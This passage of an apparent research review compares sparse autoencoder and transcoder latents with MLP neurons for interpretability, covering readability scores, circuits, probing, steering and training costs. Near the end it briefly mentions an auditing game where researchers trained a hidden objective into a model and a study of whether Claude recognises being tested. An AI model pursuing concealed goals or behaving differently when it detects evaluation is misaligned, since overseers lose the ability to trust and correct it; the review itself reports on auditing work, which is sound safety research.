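Lim and colleagues found that crowded atoms are the most likely to recur, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. Peng and colleagues interpret clusters of similar atoms as mixtures that share an ingredient, and expect them to separate in larger dictionaries with suitable sparsity. For example, one latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, which had separate latents in the largest dictionary. Both groups could be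 right, because a mixture may be the best use of a limited number of latents, and every run at that width would then tend to learn it. A latent that recurs across seeds could therefore still be a mixture that breaks up in a wider dictionary.

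## Are learned dictionaries better than individual neurons?

A network's neurons require no extra training to find and don't vary between analyses, whereas a dictionary must be trained, and most latents in a large one can change with the random seed. Training a dictionary is therefore worthwhile only if its latents do something that neurons can't, such as responding to one concept each. Early studies found latents far easier to interpret than neurons. Later studies found a much smaller gap, and neurons do better on some measures.

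Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a neuron. Some studies compare latents with MLP neurons, measured just after the nonlinearity. Others compare them with coordinates of the residual stream or the MLP block's output, spaces whose basis is at most weakly privileged. If latents outperform those coordinates, that is weak evidence that they also outperform MLP neurons.

### The studies that favoured latents

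*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) compared SAE latents with MLP neurons in a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. The SAE had 4,096 latents and was trained on 8 billion of the layer's activation vectors. One of the neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A human annotator rated neurons and latents without knowing which was which, using examples from the whole range of each unit's activations. The median latent scored 12, meaning the annotator had a confident, specific hypothesis that also fitted the unit's effect on the output. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator had no hypothesis.

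Latents also did better than neurons in automated tests. The language model Claude was given a description of what activates a unit and had to judge whether the unit promotes a particular output word. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Bricken and colleagues also give a reason to expect neurons with several meanings even in a layer without superposition. Suppose a text always has exactly one of four equally common features, each followed by its own word, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts A's word perfectly, but the rest of the time three words are equally likely, so the average loss is ¾·ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, two words are always equally likely, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training favors the neuron with two meanings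 because its loss is lower.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studied the residual stream of two small Pythia models. The activations of latents were easier to predict from descriptions than those of residual coordinates, principal components or random directions. The coordinates did no better than random directions, so they were an easy baseline to beat. Results were mixed for MLP neurons. Many latents were more interpretable than the neurons, but so many others were dead that a dictionary twice as wide as the layer might have fewer than half its latents active enough to score.

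Cunningham and colleagues found similar scores for dictionaries with fewer latents than the residual stream has dimensions. So having more latents, which could make them look better by letting each one be narrower, doesn't explain their advantage there.

Latents also scored higher than neurons in a later study of larger models, *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025). Chen, Cao and colleagues looked at the units most active on factual statements in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The correlation between predicted and real activations was about 0.6 for latents trained on the MLP neurons, and 0.13–0.18 for the neurons themselves.

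Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measure readability without descriptions. They take texts from k labelled classes, such as news topics, and record how a unit's activations are distributed in each class. The unit's separability score is

√[(H(average distribution) − average H) / log₂ k],

where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A unit that behaves identically in every class scores 0, and one whose activations never overlap between classes scores 1. With four news topics, units in Gemma-2-2B averaged 0.37, compared with 0.65 for an SAE with 16,000 latents and 0.71 for one with 65,000. The SAEs also won on the other four datasets.

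These units were coordinates of the model's hidden state, so the baseline was again easy to beat. The scoring also favours sparse units. Fereidouni and colleagues give a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all come from a single class, so a latent that fired on just two articles, both about sport, would get a perfect score. Hidden-state coordinates are almost never exactly zero, so they can't benefit from this rule.

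### Newer comparisons find a smaller gap

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) ran SAEBench on MLP neurons, treating each neuron as a latent and the vector it adds to the residual stream as its atom. The table shows their results for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The fourth column keeps only the ten largest activations for each token, and the last column uses a network with random weights.

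| Test | SAE | Transcoder | Neurons | Top ten neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description score | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Sparse probing | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Discarding weak activations almost closes the gap in description scores, and it did the same in Llama 3.1 8B. The neurons' excellent absorption scores are less meaningful, because random neurons score nearly as well. The SAE most clearly beats the neurons on spurious correlation removal, one of the two tests that Chanin recommends abandoning.

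One author also rated 200 units blind, 50 of each kind, from the ten passages that activated each unit most. The rater found a clear pattern in 14 of the plain neurons, 18 of the neurons from the top-ten version, 15 of the SAE latents and 27 of the transcoder latents. The transcoder led mostly because more of its latents responded to surface patterns, such as a particular word. All four kinds had similar numbers of units for broader concepts, from 8 to 11. Neurons were therefore still mostly unreadable, as Bricken and colleagues had found, but the SAE latents were no more readable. The sample is small, and the blinding was imperfect, since the rater recognised 86% of the plain neurons from the sizes of their activations in a separate test.

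### Strong and weak activations

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from which activations they sampled. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with sort evaluations. A language model receives ten passages that activate one unit, ten that activate another, and one further passage, which it must assign to one of the two units. Accuracy is high if each unit's passages have something recognisable in common.

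They ran the test on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents on passages with the strongest activations, but noticeably worse on passages from the whole range of activations. This fits the earlier results, since Bricken and colleagues sampled the whole range while the raters in Ye and colleagues' study saw only the top ten passages. Latents are also less consistent at weak activations, but they lose less consistency than neurons do.

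How much this counts against neurons depends on what the weak activations do. Tigges and colleagues could remove most of them from a Qwen model with little harm to the model. An analyst may therefore be able to ignore much of the range where neurons are hard to interpret, at the risk of missing something rare.

### Changing one fact without changing another

A readable unit isn't necessarily useful for editing a model. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) tested this with RAVEL edits on 40 cities, trying to change the model's answer for a city's country but not its continent, or the reverse. A learned mask selects which units to copy from a run on one city into a run on another. The score averages accuracy on country and continent.

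| Units | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for this task | 94–96 | 94–96 |
| OpenAI's TopK SAE | 73 | 70 |
| Residual stream coordinates | 71–72 | 72–73 |
| Three other SAEs | 43–59 | 39–64 |

The first row comes from distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activation space from examples of the desired edits. Its success shows that the two facts occupy separate subspaces, so a dictionary could have separated them. None of the SAEs separated them nearly as well. Some also damaged the model before any edit. GPT-2 got only about half of the cities right when one SAE's reconstructions replaced the layer 1 activations.

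The best SAE tied with the coordinates, but this doesn't show that either basis separated country from continent. The mask copied about 89% of the coordinates to change the country and about 12% to change the continent, which is close to copying everything in one case and nothing in the other. This can score well without separating the facts, because an edit can't get the continent wrong when both cities are on the same one. If 40% of the pairs shared a continent, copying everything would score 70. The best SAE's accuracies follow the same pattern, so neither basis may have separated the facts at all.

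Later studies have not settled whether latents are better than MLP neurons for changing one fact without changing others. Ye and colleagues ran RAVEL on SAEs and neurons in single MLP layers of two larger models. Other facts stayed unchanged more than 90% of the time, but the edits changed the intended fact in about 1% of cases or fewer, so these results don't show which is better.

Chen and colleagues report that removing the latents most active on a fact cut the probability of the right answer by 73–78%, while removing selected neurons cut it by 43–45%. However, they set neurons to zero directly and removed latents by replacing the whole activation vector with an edited reconstruction. Reconstruction errors could account for some of the larger drop.

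Fereidouni and colleagues tried to erase one concept from a model while preserving the others, and found that whether SAEs worked better than hidden-state coordinates depended on how they edited the units. Setting the most relevant units to zero worked better with SAEs in 19 of 40 comparisons, about what chance would give. When they instead weakened each unit according to how closely it was tied to the concept, SAEs did better in 38 of 40 comparisons with one method and all 40 with another. SAE latents are probably a better basis than hidden-state coordinates for careful edits, but these experiments didn't include MLP neurons.

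### Circuits

A circuit is a small set of units, with the connections between them, that accounts for a model's behaviour on one task. If a basis suits the model, its circuits should be small. Arora and colleagues compared circuits made of neurons and latents using two standard measures. Let m be the model's preference for the right answer, such as how much more strongly it favours "are" than "is" after "The parents". Then

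faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m₀) / (m for the full model − m₀)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m₀) / (m for the full model − m₀),

where m₀ is the preference when every unit is held at its average value. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 and m₀ is 0.5. If the circuit alone gives 3.65, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the preference is 0.85 without the circuit, the completeness is 0.1, so other units can do a little of the same work.

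Circuits of SAE latents had seemed much smaller than circuits of neurons. Arora and colleagues closed the gap with two changes. The first was to build circuits from the MLP's neurons instead of the coordinates of its output, which come after the second matrix (the down-projection). Each neuron contributes to nearly all of these coordinates, so even a computation that involves one neuron looks spread across many of them.

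The second change was a better way of ranking neurons. Removing each neuron to test its effect would take too long, so researchers estimate its contribution from gradients. For example, the nonlinearity in Llama models turns x into x·σ(x), where σ(x) is between 0 and 1. For x = 2 the result is 1.76. The gradient there is 1.09, and multiplying it by x gives an estimate of 2.18, which is too high. Integrated gradients, the usual method, averages the gradient over several values between a baseline and x. This is more accurate for one nonlinearity, but it needs a separate pass for each value and becomes noisy in deep networks.

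RelP, the replacement, treats σ(x) as a fixed number, here 0.88. The slope is then 0.88, and multiplying it by x gives exactly 1.76. RelP also freezes the attention patterns and the scaling factors that normalise each layer's input, and it splits credit equally between two signals that are multiplied together. RelP needs only one pass. These simplifications affect only the ranking, because the researchers tested the resulting circuits on the unmodified model.

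With both changes, a circuit of about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons was almost perfectly faithful and complete for subject-verb agreement, and about as small as the circuits of SAE latents. The result held when the ranking method had no paired sentences, such as "The parents" and "The parent", to compare. Neurons also reproduce the model exactly, whereas a circuit of latents may have to include the SAE's reconstruction error as an extra, uninterpretable part.

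The task is narrow, though, because all the sentences follow one of four templates, such as "The secretaries near the cars". The circuit also covers only the MLP neurons, so attention continues to work normally. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested six more varied tasks, including addition and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples, they listed the top 10% of neurons. Only about 4% of the neurons on a typical example's list appeared on at least half of the lists.

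Removing those shared neurons hurt their own task much more than removing another task's neurons did, so neuron circuits are at least task-specific. However, two ranking methods produced very different circuits for the same task, with only 16% of the neurons in either circuit appearing in both. Li and Subramani also found preliminary evidence that circuits of learned latents don't solve these problems.

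### Latents that copy neurons

If neurons and latents give similar circuits, they may be partly the same units. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked this by comparing the weights of transcoder latents with those of neurons.

In recent models, each neuron has two input directions, w_gate and w_up. The neuron computes g = w_gate·x and u = w_up·x, and its value is σ(g)·u, where σ is a nonlinearity that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. For a strong activation, the value is close to g·u, and its gradient is close to u·w_gate + g·w_up. The gradient points along w_up + w_gate if g and u are about equal, and along w_up − w_gate if u is about equal to −g. The neuron's positive and negative sides then each have a single input direction.

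A latent counts as neuron-aligned if its encoder row and its atom both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 to the input and output directions of the same neuron. The table shows how common these latents are two-thirds of the way through several models.

| Model | Share of latents | Share of latent activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
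| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (131,000 latents) | 16.2% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (cross-layer) | 13.0% | 38.0% |

In most of these transcoders, a minority of latents therefore accounts for most activations, and that minority largely copies neurons. The neuron-aligned share of latents rises with the size of the Gemma model because the dictionary stays the same width while the number of neurons grows. Some of these latents are duplicates, since the Gemma 3 27B transcoder has about 97,000 of them but the layer has only 43,000 neuron directions, counting both signs.

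Latents that align with a neuron don't copy it exactly. In Gemma 3 4B, they typically fire about a third as often as the neuron, in a subset of the same contexts. Transcoders may be more likely to copy neurons that are easier to interpret. When Ye and colleagues rated neurons from Gemma-2-2B, 23 of the 50 that closely matched a transcoder latent had a clear pattern, compared with 9 of the 50 without a match.

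Neuron-aligned latents also account for most of the transcoder's resemblance to the original computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians, matrices that describe how a small change in each input affects each output. In Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP block's. The neuron-aligned latents alone matched this figure, while the other latents together reached about 0.05. The block's strongest neurons, equal in number to the active latents, did as well as the full transcoder or better in late layers. A Jacobian describes only small changes, so this test doesn't measure how well each basis predicts the effect of a large edit.

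The same latents make up a large share of those that recur between training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders with different random seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the latents in each that had a close match in the other.

| Latents in the transcoder | Latents that recur | Share of those that are neuron-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 74% |
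| 128,000 | 16,500 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% |

Increasing the transcoder's width about thirtyfold barely doubled the number of recurring latents, bringing it close to the number of neuron directions in the layer (20,480). In the widest transcoder, slightly more than half of the recurring latents were not neuron-aligned, but these rarely fired. When weighted by activity, neuron-aligned latents made up 71–79% of the recurring latents at every width.

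These runs used about 490 million tokens, far fewer than Gerasimov and colleagues needed before stability levelled off in GPT-2. Many latents that weren't neuron-aligned also stayed close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48, which alone would make runs with different seeds disagree. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most live latents moved far from their starting points. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that many latents in such transcoders recur without matching a neuron, but they haven't worked out what those latents represent. Longer training might therefore uncover more repeatable structure beyond the neurons.

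Initializing the transcoder's encoder rows at neuron directions instead of random ones raised the share of latents whose encoder row resembled a neuron after training from 11% to 92%. Training also reached the same loss faster. Reconstruction error therefore did little to push the transcoder away from the neurons.

Two previously studied behaviours illustrate the overlap between latents and neurons. Language models have units that track position in a line of text, which helps the models predict line breaks. Of eight such latents in a Gemma 3 4B transcoder, seven followed the response of a single neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B, earlier work had traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer. Removing the contributions of the latents aligned with those neurons cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, while removing those of other latents had no strong effect.

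### What transcoders add

Transcoders reproduce a block's output better than individual neurons do. In Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the strongest neurons gives a larger error than always predicting the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski corrected for this by training a linear map on the output of the neurons they kept. The reconstructions were still worse than the transcoder's, but using them in the model changed its predictions less than using the transcoder's did. They infer that some of what a transcoder reconstructs has no influence on the model's behaviour.

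The comparison is uneven because the linear map was trained partly to match the model's predictions, while the transcoders had no such training. Such training erased a similar gap in Bushnaq and colleagues' comparison with parameter decomposition, and it might shrink this one.

Transcoders also represent rare concepts that have no neuron of their own. On 113 ordinary classification tasks, the best single neuron did better on average than the best single latent in all nine comparisons, but transcoders were consistently better at detecting word pairs. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore tested 1,500 pairs, such as "social security", in the first six layers. The classifier had to distinguish passages containing each pair from passages containing only one of its words. They then checked whether the chosen unit's strongest activation in a large body of text was on the pair itself.

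| Model | Neurons | Transcoder latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, Matryoshka transcoder | 0.6% | 21.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B, plain TopK transcoder | 0.6% | 2.6% |

Of all the comparisons, this one favors latents most clearly, though the result depends heavily on the transcoder's design. It also confirms that probing scores can mislead. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron ranked a passage with the pair above one without it 89% of the time on average, yet none of the chosen neurons responded most strongly to its pair. This makes the neurons' better results on the 113 tasks less convincing.

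Some latents do separate the meanings of polysemantic neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 activate, each of which also has other meanings. The transcoder has latents that combine two to four neurons and respond only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses such combinations as units or whether they are only convenient for the transcoder.

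### Which basis wins where

The case for neurons is strongest in the second half of a model. In Gemma 3 4B, neuron-aligned latents account for almost none of the activity in the first layers and pass 50% around the middle. Cunningham and colleagues found a related pattern in Pythia-70M, where latents' advantage in readability shrank with depth and nearly vanished in the last layer. They compared latents with residual coordinates rather than neurons, so the two results may have different causes. The pattern in Gemma may arise because early MLP neurons are more polysemantic, so a transcoder gains less by copying them.

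| Measure | Better basis | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Readability of strong activations | About equal | Middle and later layers of Gemma and Llama models |
| Readability over the whole range | Latents | One-layer model; later layer of Gemma 3 4B |
| Rare word pairs | Latents, by a wide margin in Gemma 3 4B | First six layers |
| Reconstruction of a block's output | Latents | Most layers |
| Small circuits | About equal | Whole model, subject-verb agreement |
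| Matching the model's predictions | Neurons, after extra training | Whole model |
| Local resemblance to the original computation | Neurons | Later layers |
| Separating two related facts | Unresolved for MLP neurons | Early and middle layers |

An analyst studying the later layers can therefore start with the strongest neuron activations and train a transcoder only if they leave something unexplained. For rare concepts in early layers, it is better to start with a dictionary, at least in dense models, which use all their neurons on every token. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, have far more neurons that can specialise. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, one such model, the best neuron responded most strongly to the right word pair 20.1% of the time, about as often as the latents of the Matryoshka transcoder for Qwen 3 4B.

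## When is a learned dictionary worth its cost?

Studying individual neurons or using labelled examples takes less compute than learning a dictionary. For example, an analyst who wants to detect harmful requests can train a linear probe on the activation vectors of labelled harmful and harmless requests, without first learning thousands of other directions. In 2025, several teams compared dictionaries with methods like this, and the dictionaries usually performed worse. The main remaining reason to learn a dictionary is to discover features that nobody knows to label in advance.

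### Detecting a known concept

There was reason to expect latents to help, because a probe on raw activations can use any direction, including ones that track coincidences in the training examples. A probe restricted to a few meaningful latents has fewer chances to fit such coincidences, so it might do better when labels are scarce or noisy, or when the test texts differ from the training texts.

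*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested sparse autoencoders on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page. The team encoded Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text, then trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. Five baseline methods, including ordinary logistic regression, used the raw activations.

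The main comparison tests whether adding SAE probes to a set of other methods improves results when the researchers use the method that does best on validation data for each task. With up to 1,024 training examples, they chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score on new data was slightly lower than without SAE probes in the set. Adding SAE probes also didn't help on average with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up only 5% of the data. When labels are wrong, validation data can't identify the best method, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did no better.

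Latents often generalised worse too. One latent detected the English phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the researchers translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

In an earlier Anthropic study, SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text did slightly better than the baseline on one dataset. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the same method on 60 datasets, the share of datasets where SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then strengthened the baseline in a similar way, with a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and the share fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes this as a recurring pattern, in which promising SAE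 results disappeared once the team found a strong baseline.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task with more practical importance, detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included new jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards) and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

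A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, even on the new prompts. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team put less effort into SAE research afterwards, though it kept SAEs as one tool among others.

Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that these experiments don't test whether a dictionary is any good. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce better probes, because a classifier that depends on only a few concepts won't necessarily generalise better. He thinks a fairer test would let a person read the latents and decide which ones the probe may use. A DeepMind researcher replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but such a large gap suggests that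 either the SAE failed to capture the right concept or the model has no single concept of harmful intent.

This objection doesn't apply to one of the DeepMind results. The team also trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, with no limit on the number of latents, and these probes also did significantly worse on new prompts. The reconstructions had therefore lost information about harmful intent that was present in the original activations.

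### Steering a model towards a concept

Researchers can use a direction to detect a concept, or to steer a model by adding the direction to the activations at every token. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for both on 500 concepts at each of four layers in Gemma-2-2B and 9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE latents, so each had a latent that was supposed to represent it.

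The competing methods used 144 short texts per concept, half of which contained it. The simplest, difference in means, computes

w = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it).

The inner product of w with an activation vector detects the concept, and adding a multiple of w to the activation vector steers the model towards it. To evaluate steering, a language model scored each response 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero.

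| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
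| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The two SAE rows suggest that poor descriptions caused most of the detection gap. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled texts to choose the latent, detection nearly matched the best methods. But counting words did almost as well, so this was an easy test. Choosing a latent that detected better didn't improve steering, and the linear probe, which was among the best detectors, steered worse than the SAE.

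In a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) kept the SAEs but replaced the descriptions. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma-2-9B and matched latents to the tags users had given the posts, such as "baseball". A latent matched a tag well if it was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely elsewhere. They also required that strengthening the latent make related words more likely. On several forums, the chosen latents steered about as well as the LoRA models in *AxBench*, though less well than prompting.

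This result shows that some latents steer well when their labels are right, but Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches, so a dictionary may not have such a latent for every concept an analyst wants. The comparison with LoRA is also indirect, since the LoRA scores came from the original 500 concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, so the new ones may be easier.

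### Do readable latents steer well?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, covering five designs and six sparsity levels. They measured each SAE's readability with a description score and its steering with a score like the one in *AxBench*. Kendall's rank correlation between the two scores was 0.30, which means that, ignoring ties, the more readable of two randomly chosen SAEs also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs and absent among those with more than 500 active latents per token.

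The researchers then looked for latents that steer well. They strengthened one latent at a time and measured the change in −log p, where p is the probability of the model's top next token. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, for example, −log p falls from 0.69 to 0.22. They selected latents that caused large changes in either direction. This selection raised the average steering score from 0.13 to 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and from 0.14 to 0.29 in Gemma-2-9B. Among the selected latents, the correlation with readability fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

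The gain is probably somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues tried several candidate groups and reported the best-steering one for each SAE. Selection also doesn't help someone who needs a particular concept whose latent steers badly. The correlations compare whole dictionaries, so they don't show whether a readable latent steers better than an unreadable one from the same dictionary.

Reliable steering also requires a latent to have similar effects in different texts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents meet this requirement. They removed each latent from Gemma-2-2B's activations in up to 64 contexts, recorded how the score of every possible next token changed, and checked whether the changes pointed in the same direction across contexts.

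Across three SAEs, 10,632 latents were involved in recalling a city's country and were active in enough contexts to judge their effects. Only 25 of these had one consistent effect, and the effects of about 2,000 more varied within a small number of dimensions. Latents for tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt were even less consistent, which makes sense because the right output changes with the word. Such latents can still matter a great deal. Removing nine of them cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18%, while removing nine other latents with similar activity left it at 94% on average.

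The exact counts depend on the researchers' cut-offs for consistency. The problem may not be specific to SAEs. Removing a latent always changes the activations along the same direction, so the variation in its effects arises in later layers, which would also act on a direction found from labelled examples. If one latent can have different effects in different contexts, we can't assume that two latents with similar descriptions are interchangeable, though the experiment did not compare such pairs directly.

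### Finding what nobody labelled

An analyst can use a dictionary to find concepts that no one has thought to label, which is not possible with a probe. For example, to generate hypotheses about how two groups of texts differ, the analyst can run both through a model, list the latents whose activity differs most between them, and read the descriptions of those latents.

Kantamneni and colleagues did this with a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT. One latent separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation, so they checked the last character of each text. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space, so a probe could do well without learning anything about writing style. In the DeepMind study, latents exposed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as closing brackets.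 The team removed these differences before comparing methods.

Dictionaries were not essential for these discoveries. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most to punctuation. Smith and colleagues think they could have found their formatting problem without SAEs, given more time. Dictionaries can still help, because many latents already have published descriptions, and a list of latents can separate several differences that a probe combines into one direction.

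In another case, a latent offered more than convenience. It fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard grammar dataset labelled as correct. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences and disagreed with 25% of the dataset's labels. An ordinary probe also flagged many of the errors, but the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, probably because the probe was trained on the faulty labels and the SAE was not. Over the whole test set, however, the two were about equally accurate, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

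Laboratories have also used interpretability methods to audit language models, with similarly mixed results. In an Anthropic auditing game, teams tried to find a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a model. SAEs initially looked like the leading technique, but Marks reports that semantic search, which retrieves text by meaning, proved a good alternative. He concludes that training data is easier to understand without interpretability methods than he had realised. Anthropic later studied whether Claude Sonnet recognises when someone is testing it. Nanda (2025) reports in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering worked better there than complex methods. Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, cites this work to argue that researchers should test their methods on concrete safety problems instead of aiming for a complete understanding of a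 model.

Marks thinks that discovering unexpected problems accounts for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability. He puts more weight on cases where the problem is known but no data isolates it. For example, a classifier might rely on gender when it should judge profession. If the two always go together in the training data, labels can't separate them, but an analyst can delete the latents for gender. Marks and colleagues did this successfully. The result is less impressive because deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too, but that wouldn't work for a concept with no obvious vocabulary. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases will be common, since a determined team could usually create the missing data.

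### What a dictionary costs

Google DeepMind reports that training its Gemma Scope SAEs took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, or roughly 6 × 10²² operations, and involved storing about 20 pebibytes of activations. On chips that sustain 10¹⁴ operations per second and rent for $1.50 an hour, this computation would cost about $260,000, not counting storage or running the language models to produce the activations.

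Labelled examples are far cheaper than a learned dictionary. Wu and colleagues had a language model write examples for less than $0.00006 each, so 144 cost less than one cent. At that price, 144 examples for each of 16,000 concepts, as many as a small SAE has latents, would cost less than $140. Difference in means then requires only running the texts through the model and taking two averages. An analyst can also add a concept at any time, whereas a dictionary that lacks it may need retraining.

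The cost is lower than these figures for anyone who can download a dictionary, as is possible for Gemma 2. But a published dictionary may not suit the task. DeepMind's original SAEs for the chat version of Gemma were not trained on the model's own replies, and the team got its best results on detecting harmful intent only after training them further.

Checking the descriptions takes additional work. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone searching the descriptions for Italy would have missed it. The matching procedure of Jørgensen and Hansen can correct such errors and takes less than a day on one powerful machine for most forums, but it requires labelled texts, which removes much of the reason for using an SAE. Average description scores can also be misleadingly high. Smith and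 colleagues point out that the usual average counts every latent equally, even though a few unclear latents may fire on a large share of tokens.

The reconstruction error is another drawback, and spending more money on better descriptions doesn't reduce it. When steering, Jørgensen and Hansen add the error back after editing a latent, so the rest of the activation vector stays intact. This protects the model's behaviour but doesn't make the error interpretable. An analyst who searches the latents for signs of harmful intent and finds none can't rule out that the signal is in the error. If she can write examples of what she is looking for, a linear probe on the raw activations is an easy way to check.
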